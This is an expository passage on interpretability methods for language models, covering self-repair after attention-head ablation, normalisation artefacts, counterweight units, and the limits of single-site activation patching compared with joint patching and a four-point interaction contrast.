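"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports ablating individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. Many later layers compensated for the missing head, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded what the ablation had removed, so the model did better without the head.

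Part of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, which magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, and removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 magnifies the rest by 2%. The logit changes by

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

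instead of −0.5. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. It is a corruption artefact in the strict sense, since it comes from the way the ablation changes the vector's length. They suggest freezing the normalisation during the ablation, or at least avoiding replacement with zero, which tends to change the length most.

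Some self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the removed one. If an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, removing the early component also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3*x*, although no other component has taken over the early one's function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the three Name Movers to the two Negative Name Movers, which have less to suppress once the Name Movers are gone.

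According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three Name Movers lowers the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response supports the answer. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

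The study identified backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the Name Movers, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. As a control, it removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage. Those removals did not reveal the backups, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers rather than to damage in general.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups do not switch on at all. They studied four models that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They varied these neurons gradually between their value on one statement (a dose λ of 1) and their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer (a dose of −1). A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues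 instead fitted a straight line to each later unit's contribution:

contribution = own + *γλ*

A unit with a negative *γ* is called a counterweight because its contribution grows as the main signal weakens. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

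This is good evidence for a gradual response, but a negative slope does not show that a unit normally opposes the answer. A unit that already helps a little, and helps more as the main signal weakens, would also have a negative slope. The Backup Name Movers as a group seem to behave this way, since their direct contribution was already positive before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their test does not rule out other smooth curves.

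### An interaction that single-site patching cannot detect

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that, even if no component compensates for another, patching one site at a time generally cannot determine how sites interact. For example, if patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, we generally cannot tell from this whether the head would still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head.

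Let A feed B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers *a* and *b*, with clean values *a*₀ and *b*₀. Assume that the connection is linear, so B computes *b* = *ma* + *c*. Single-site patching then reaches only two lines in the plane of possible outputs:

- Patching A lets B recompute, so the state stays on the line *b* = *ma* + *c*.
- Patching B leaves A at its clean value, so the state stays on the line *a* = *a*₀.

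A polynomial that is zero everywhere on the line *a* = *a*₀ must contain the factor *a* − *a*₀. One that is zero on the line *b* = *ma* + *c* must contain the factor *b* − *ma* − *c*. The simplest term that is zero on both is their product:

*g* = (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*)

Adding any multiple of *g* to an explanation of the model leaves all its predictions for single-site patching unchanged.

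For example, let *b* = ½*a* + 1, with clean values *a*₀ = 0 and *b*₀ = 1. One explanation predicts an output of *a* + *b*, and its rival predicts *a* + *b* + *g*:

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | Without *g* | With *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

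Repeating the single-site patches with more donor prompts would not help, because every new state would lie on one of the same two lines.

Kadu and colleagues also calculated how much of the function single-site patching leaves undetermined. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. Along each line it becomes a cubic in one variable, with 4 coefficients, and the two lines share the clean state. Single-site patching therefore gives 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints and leaves 3 of the 10 coefficients (30.0%) undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and only 16 constraints, which leaves 40 coefficients (71.4%) undetermined.

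These figures apply to exactly linear connections. With a normalisation, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected. With a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial term can go completely undetected.

Connections in trained models are not exactly linear, so Kadu and colleagues tested whether single-site patching gives weak evidence of an interaction rather than none. They examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In all of them, single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic term. But in 171, the mean square of *g* was more than ten times larger on states with both sites patched than on single-site states. An interaction of this form would therefore be easy to overlook, though the result does not show that the models contain one. The runs also share prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues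 chose the analysis after inspecting the data.

### The four-point contrast

To measure the interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues compare B's effect before and after a change to A. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the output when A is set to *u* and B to *v*, with 0 standing for the clean value. The four-point contrast is

*T* = [*Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0)] − [*Y*(0, *v*) − *Y*(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect with A changed, and the second is B's effect with A clean. In the example, *T* is (5 − 3) − (3 − 1) = 0 without *g* and (7 − 1) − (3 − 1) = 4 with it. The formula has the same structure as the gap between noising and denoising, with B in place of the rest of the model.

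They applied it to GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, with S-Inhibition Heads as A and Name Movers as B. For each of 31 runs, they calculated how much changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect, as a root mean square over 256 combinations. The median across runs was 2.62% of the effect's typical size, and the median of the largest change in each run was 17.4%. The single-site results could not have replaced this measurement, because a cubic model fitted to them missed the contrast by a median of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

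A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its size criteria in all 8 sentence templates. But it also required a comparison with control heads that have no known role in the task, and most of the controls' contrasts were too close to rounding error to measure reliably. Kadu and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory.

The small contrast shows that the outputs of the two kinds of head add up almost independently once both are set. It does not rule out a larger interaction, because S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and this experiment blocked that route by fixing the Name Movers' outputs. The large interaction for head 9.9 came from experiments in which later components could respond.

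### What joint patching costs and adds

For each pair of replacement values, the contrast needs only two extra runs, one with both sites patched and one with A patched while B is held clean. Choosing the sites takes most of the computation, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger groups can behave in ways that don't show up in any pair. Ranking heads by the growth in their effect avoids this search, since the computation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the experimenter must already know which main components to remove.

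Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the well-studied indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number describes the importance of the other heads, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, because they then favoured the wrong name.

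Joint patches can also create artefacts by combining activations that never occur together, which can activate a dormant pathway. Comparisons with single-site patching can mislead if the two methods use different ranges of values. Kadu and colleagues at first let their single-site patches, but not their joint patches, go beyond the donor's value. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching then seemed to constrain some interaction less well than single-site patching. After they matched the ranges, this happened in only 9.

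The sharp peak for factual recall came partly from restoring a sliding window of adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda suggest two possible reasons why this had a larger effect than the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may perform a step together that none can perform alone, like the inputs of an AND gate. Alternatively, restoring the whole window may stop corrupted information from passing through it, which restoring one layer cannot do. In the second case, the height of the peak depends partly on the width of the window. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first, using windows only when the individual effects are small, and attributing the result to the whole window, not to the layer at its centre.
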